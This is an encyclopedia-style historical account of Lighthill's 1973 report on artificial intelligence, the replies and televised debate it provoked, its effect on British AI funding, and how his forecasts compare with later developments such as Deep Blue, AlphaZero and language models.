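Lighthill thought progress was worst in category B. Robots that combined a camera with a mechanical hand needed a great deal of computer time just to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes. Even the sort of coordination that an octopus can learn was formidably hard to engineer. Many researchers had therefore given up on physical robots and worked on problem solving in simplified settings such as a chessboard or an imaginary table-top.

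Some scientists whom Lighthill called "able and respected" were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He said these predictions justified comparing earlier ones with what had happened since.

He used chess as his test. Computers calculate far faster than people, but chess has so many possible positions that speed alone may not be enough to win. Computer manufacturers had a commercial reason to pay for a spectacular victory. Yet after about twenty-five years, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs, and masters beat them easily.

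The chess programs looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with an evaluation function, a formula that measures many features of a position and gives each a weight. People had written the whole formula from their own knowledge of chess, so Lighthill concluded that the intelligence was human and the computer contributed only speed, reliability and obedience. He wrote that learning programs were not considered applicable to computer chess at the time. This part of his argument is about who deserves credit for the moves, so it would apply equally to a program of the same kind that beat every master.

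#### Winograd's program

Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU, a recent program that had made some researchers optimistic again. Terry Winograd had written it for his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Users conversed with it by typing in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It accepted commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where things were and where they had been.

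Lighthill found most papers on AI "depressingly turgid", but he enjoyed reading this thesis and agreed that building the robot had succeeded to an extent that people working on eye-hand machines had not dreamt of. He did not think this justified category B, because it had taken a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. The table-top world was small enough for the program to resolve ambiguous sentences by proving theorems about it, but in a much wider world the combinatorial explosion would hinder this. He thought the thesis contributed most to the psychology of language, by showing how much understanding a sentence depends on knowing about the things it describes, so he counted the most impressive robot of the time mainly as a success for category C.

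### The forecast

Lighthill expected AI to split up over the next twenty-five years. Some areas in categories A and C would make very substantial progress, and each category would form much closer links with its own field of application than with B. Automation researchers would learn the technical and economic details of particular industries and work with control engineers. He thought automating factory assembly was one of the most promising areas, and the Japanese government had just announced a £40 million programme to do it. Researchers on the brain would draw closer to psychology and neurobiology. Category B would keep falling short of its larger aims and lose prestige and, eventually, funding.

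Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, because he thought such speculation too uncertain to mention or to use in any decision about research. His statement that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever" therefore left open whether one could ever exist. He reported a general view that nobody would build, before the century ended, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge. He came closest to claiming a permanent limit when he said that software "may actually be" unable to simulate the brain's capacity to organise itself.

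### What he did not recommend

Lighthill wrote no summary because he thought a report like this was valuable only to people who read all of it. Others have since summarised it, and some of their summaries are more extreme than the report itself. A few say that he gave AI no future. *Should Research into Artificial Intelligence Be Stopped?*, a WeAreSTS podcast episode with Agar, gives Lighthill's answer as "Yes" in its full title.

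The published text supports neither claim. Lighthill saw "definite (though not overwhelming)" promise in categories A and C, and he expected some kinds of robot to survive within them. He offered no detailed, costed recommendations and left project decisions to the SRC's boards and committees. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, a former civil servant's review of the forecasts, Lam (1990) finds that the report had far more effect than its literal meaning justified, especially on the great majority who had not read it.

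Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, says that Lighthill called the bridge (category B) unnecessary, which is closer to the text. Lighthill did not ask the SRC to stop paying for category B, but he told it that the work was failing and would lose its funding. Council members could easily have taken this as advice. The comments on British research that he removed before publication may have been more direct.

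## The replies, University College London and the test of his forecasts, 1973 to today

The SRC printed four replies with Lighthill's report, and Chilton Computing reproduces them all. Stuart Sutherland and Donald Michie defended category B, the work on robots and general problem solving that Lighthill thought was failing. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Christopher Longuet-Higgins did too, though less completely than some accounts suggest.

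Sutherland kept Lighthill's three letters but wanted B to stand for basic research. Its aim was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or resembled anything in the brain. Lighthill had judged this work by what it contributed to automation and brain research. Sutherland objected that Lighthill gave no reason why a theory of intelligent mechanisms was not worth having for its own sake. The objection is correct about the published text and is probably the most damaging one anyone made to it.

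Sutherland also defended work on robots. A machine with a camera has to handle images that no person has tidied up, and researchers had not known how messy ordinary images are until they tried to process them. Some edges of an object leave no visible line, and some lines are not edges, so the program needs knowledge of solid objects to interpret the image. He was less convincing about the combinatorial explosion. He fairly pointed out that AI researchers had known about it for years and that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would get round it. But he conceded that no one could see how to make a program create its own heuristics, which a general program would have to do.

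Needham rejected another common defence of category B, that it had produced valuable programming techniques. Many of them, he said, were older than AI researchers supposed or had come from elsewhere. He did mention one general principle for using heuristics, a theorem that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved in 1968. It concerns the search for the cheapest route through a network. The program always extends the partial route with the lowest value of

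f = g + h

where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h is never too high, the first complete route the program selects is the cheapest. To see why, let C be the cost of the cheapest route. Until the program completes that route, it always has some part of it in hand, and for that part f is at most C. It will therefore extend that part before it selects any complete route costing more than C.

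On a road map, the straight-line distance can serve as h, so nobody has to supply expert knowledge of the roads. The three men worked on Shakey, a mobile robot in California, so the theorem came from the kind of research that Lighthill doubted. But the theorem guarantees the best route, not a quick search, and Needham did not expect to find many more such principles.

Longuet-Higgins thought that the main justification for AI was what it revealed about human thought, and Bushell places him firmly on Lighthill's side. The only disagreement Longuet-Higgins declared was that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He wanted programs that expressed theories of vision, memory and language, because running such a program immediately exposes faults in the theory. He proposed the name "cognitive science" for the subjects involved, from mathematics and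 linguistics to psychology and physiology. But he had some sympathy for Sutherland's basic research. Planning a chess strategy and reading an aunt's handwriting seemed to him to need the same general skill of quickly bringing together wide knowledge.

Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions, and that their names were on his list only because he had read their work. Lighthill's wording does not separate the people he read from the people he wrote to, so the list does not show whether Michie was right. Michie's better argument was an analogy from Lighthill's own field. Aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight are connected by the science of aerodynamics, not by wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing it. In the same way, robots were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence. Michie admitted that this theory was still primitive,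 so Lighthill could have answered that he had judged what existed.

McCarthy reviewed the report in 1974 and repeated Sutherland's main point. He also corrected Lighthill's view that a program's chess knowledge lay in the formula that scores positions. McCarthy wrote that the first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experiments showed that programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play. He dismissed the comparison with automatic landing too, because an airliner has radio signals and a clear runway. He argued that AI would be necessary for landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it.

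McCarthy said that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but he admitted that some had briefly expected too much of general theorem provers, which was much of what Lighthill had alleged. He called AI "only moderately successful" so far, and he criticised colleagues who made a computer do something new without explaining how the program worked.

### The television debate

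Lighthill also defended his view on television, in "The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage", part of the BBC series *Controversy* (1971 to 1975). In each programme, a speaker put a contentious thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience in the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution in London (Cole, 2017). The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory as the other speakers, with Sir George Porter in the chair.

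Sources disagree about whether the debate took place in May or June 1973. *BBC TV* (University of Edinburgh's AIAI, 2017) and Chilton Computing both give June. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in a computer file dated 22 June. He could have saved the file again after the debate, but he probably last saved it before speaking, so late June is the most likely date.

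In these notes McCarthy planned to ask why anyone should say the field had failed after only twenty-five years, and whether Lighthill would advise geneticists to work on elephants. AI researchers compared chess to the fruit fly, which geneticists use because it is convenient rather than because they want to improve flies.

In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), McCarthy recalled pointing out during the debate that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He wrote that Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, that this left him "completely floored", and that the BBC cut the exchange. This is one opponent's memory after seventeen years, in a draft that also gives the wrong year for the debate.

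An earlier letter supports a milder version. McCarthy (1974) told the producer that Lighthill had called hydrodynamics "to some extent played out". McCarthy regretted that the BBC had cut this remark but kept his own retort, that he did not identify the field of AI with his career. He otherwise thought the editing fair. (He dated the letter January 1973, before the debate, but the file date shows that he had written the old year by mistake.) Lighthill probably said something pessimistic about his own subject, but he went on working in it for the rest of his life.

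### Funding and the "AI winter"

In June 1972 the SRC's computing committee had recommended more support for machine intelligence. Michie maintains that the Council endorsed this plan and never formally considered Lighthill's report, which Flowers had commissioned personally. But support for Michie's robot project ended in February 1973, two months before the report came out. By then the robot, Freddy, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie recalls that most of the researchers who lost their posts went abroad.

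Lighthill's influence is hard to separate from other causes. Sutherland, the main defender of basic AI, had himself told the SRC that much British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He also said that spending a large sum at once, such as £1 million, would not be worthwhile. He wanted long-term support for a few able people and an American computer for them to use. Michie disputed Sutherland's low opinion of British research.

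Lam suggests how the report could have had a large effect without making detailed recommendations. He had sat on a government research board and on a jury at about the same time, and found that in both, people who did not know what to think were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. In the same way, the report's reputation could have swayed committee members who had never read it.

At Edinburgh, a university committee looked into the continuing quarrels and reported in 1974. The university then replaced the School of Artificial Intelligence with a single department and gave Michie a separate research unit, while Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Howe describes a decade-long loss of confidence in AI, the so-called AI winter. Chilton Computing uses almost the same words, so the two accounts are probably not independent.

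Edinburgh continued to produce important work in those years. David Warren developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, a large 1980s government programme to build computers for AI. The department also began teaching undergraduates.

Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. By one measure in his slides, it nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. His evidence is largely American, and the United States had many more AI researchers than Britain. "Winter" therefore seems a fair description of what happened to Michie and to basic AI research in Britain, but a poor one of the field as a whole. McCarthy supposed in 1990 that the report had done little harm except to Britain's competitive position.

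### University College London and his later views on AI

University College London grew during Lighthill's ten years as Provost. The Institute of Archaeology joined it in 1986, and its medical school merged with the Middlesex Hospital's in 1987.

He kept up his research as well. In *The recently recognized failure of predictability in Newtonian dynamics* (1986), he explained that Newton's laws do not always make the future predictable in practice. Even a pendulum can move chaotically if its support moves back and forth in the right way. In a chaotic system a small error ε in measuring the starting state grows roughly as εe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. It reaches the largest error anyone can tolerate, E, after a time

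T = (1/λ) ln(E/ε)

Suppose errors grow tenfold every five days and the first measurement is a thousand times more accurate than the forecast needs to be. The forecast is then useful for fifteen days, and instruments ten times as accurate would add only five more. Faster computers bring similarly small gains against the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill apologised on behalf of his profession for misleading the educated public about determinism.

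By this time the government was returning to AI. Japan's programme had alarmed officials, and in 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. Its organisers called the AI part "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". Michie thinks they avoided the words "artificial intelligence" because of Lighthill, and says machine learning did not fit easily under the new name. The programme still helped Edinburgh's AI department, where the academic staff rose from four to fifteen.

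Lighthill had praised the plans for Alvey in a letter of November 1982 to John Kingman, who then headed the research council. According to Agar, he told Kingman that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" and that Michie had moved to the sidelines. He complained about people who wanted AI to dabble in the prospering neurosciences at the expense of struggling British industry. The work at Edinburgh was good, but the department had only four academic staff, so "flourish" was an overstatement.

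In an interview with *Machine Intelligence News* in February 1986, Lighthill said AI had developed very much as he had forecast. He described his purpose in 1972 as "damping down the enthusiasm" for cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each side could develop as it needed to.

Michie answered in 1990 that this cooperation was central to AI. Many companies had tried to build expert systems, programs that give specialist advice, by asking experts what rules they followed. Psychologists could have told them that this often fails, because skilled people lose the ability to describe what they do. A typist can type the alphabet in seconds but takes minutes to mark the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard. Inferring the rules from the experts' decisions worked better. The example is a good argument for cooperation, but Lighthill can hardly bear all the blame for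 the failures, since Michie says that Japan's programme made the same mistake.

Lighthill died on 17 July 1998, aged seventy-four, while swimming round the Channel Island of Sark. According to one obituary, he was the first person to swim round it, in 1973.

### The forecasts and what happened

In several of his best-known remarks, Lighthill was judging work done up to 1972, not forecasting. The table compares both his judgements and his forecasts with the state of AI at the end of the century, which was as far ahead as he forecast.

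| Lighthill in 1972 | By 2000 |
|---|---|
| Most observers expected no highly general, learning system with a large store of knowledge this century | Nobody had built one |
| Chess programs played like county club amateurs | IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion |
| Money spent on recognising ordinary speech was "wholly wasted" | Shops sold programs that took dictation at normal speed, with errors |
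| Handwriting was "completely out of reach" | Machines read many handwritten addresses and cheques |
| Prospects for commercially useful translation were poor | Translation programs were on sale, but people had to correct the results |
| Factory assembly was among the most promising areas | Robots were common in factories, mostly for narrow, repeated tasks |

When Lam checked the forecasts in 1990, he found more right than wrong. No system for recognising continuous speech had reached the market by then, and computers still mostly could not read handwriting. A decade later, he would have had to count both forecasts against Lighthill. But Lighthill was right on the largest question, and the scientists who had written to him predicting an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s were wrong.

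Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost exactly twenty-five years after the report. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, and its makers had worked with grandmasters on the formula that scored them. Lighthill could therefore still have argued that people supplied the intelligence and the computer only added speed. The result was harder to reconcile with McCarthy's view, because he had expected master-level chess to need the recognition of patterns and ideas, beyond better versions of the existing search methods. He had also bet £250 on computer chess improving by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the best program that year.

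Lighthill's forecast that AI would split in two was only partly right. Researchers on speech, vision and robotics did form specialised communities with their own methods, but in 1998 Edinburgh combined its departments of artificial intelligence, cognitive science and computer science in a single School of Informatics. Neural networks are a more serious problem for Lighthill, who had discussed them only as models of the brain. Lam noticed that by the late 1980s engineers were using simplified versions to recognise patterns. The technique had moved from brain research (category C) to automation (category A), which Lighthill had thought should have little to do with each other.

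### The combinatorial explosion today

The systems that have done most to undermine Lighthill's general argument are also built on neural networks. He had reasoned that only human knowledge of the particular problem could contain the combinatorial explosion, so successful programs would be specialised.

In 2017 the company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games to learn from. Within a day of playing against itself, it became stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, though it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. It had learned which moves were worth examining, something that neither Lighthill nor Sutherland could see how to achieve in 1972.

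Large language models have the generality that AlphaZero lacked. They are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, and a single model can translate, write programs and discuss almost any subject. By 2026 they were also proving results that mathematicians had sought for decades, and some of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A simplified calculation shows how learning changes the search. Suppose again that a proof has twelve steps, with ten possible rules at each step and only one correct sequence.

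- A program that guesses blindly has one chance in 10¹² of getting the whole proof right.
- If training raises the chance of choosing the right rule to 90 per cent at each step, the chance for the whole proof is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. Three or four attempts will usually be enough.
- For a proof of a thousand steps, the chance falls to about one in 10⁴⁶, and the explosion is back.
- If the program can divide the long proof into 83 or so short ones and check each separately, the attempts add up instead of multiplying. About 300 will do.

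The last case applies only if the program can divide the proof, which may be the hardest part. But it shows why a proof checker is useful. Lighthill thought the logician's axioms fitted badly with heuristic programs. Now a trained model can propose steps, and a logical system can reject the bad ones.

Lighthill was right that blind search is hopeless, and combinatorial explosion remains a problem without a good way to narrow the search. He was also partly right about human knowledge, since language models learn most of what they know from things people have written. But he wrongly thought that people would have to put that knowledge in one problem at a time. He expected a larger store of knowledge to make a general program harder to build, whereas training on a much larger store made the general models possible.
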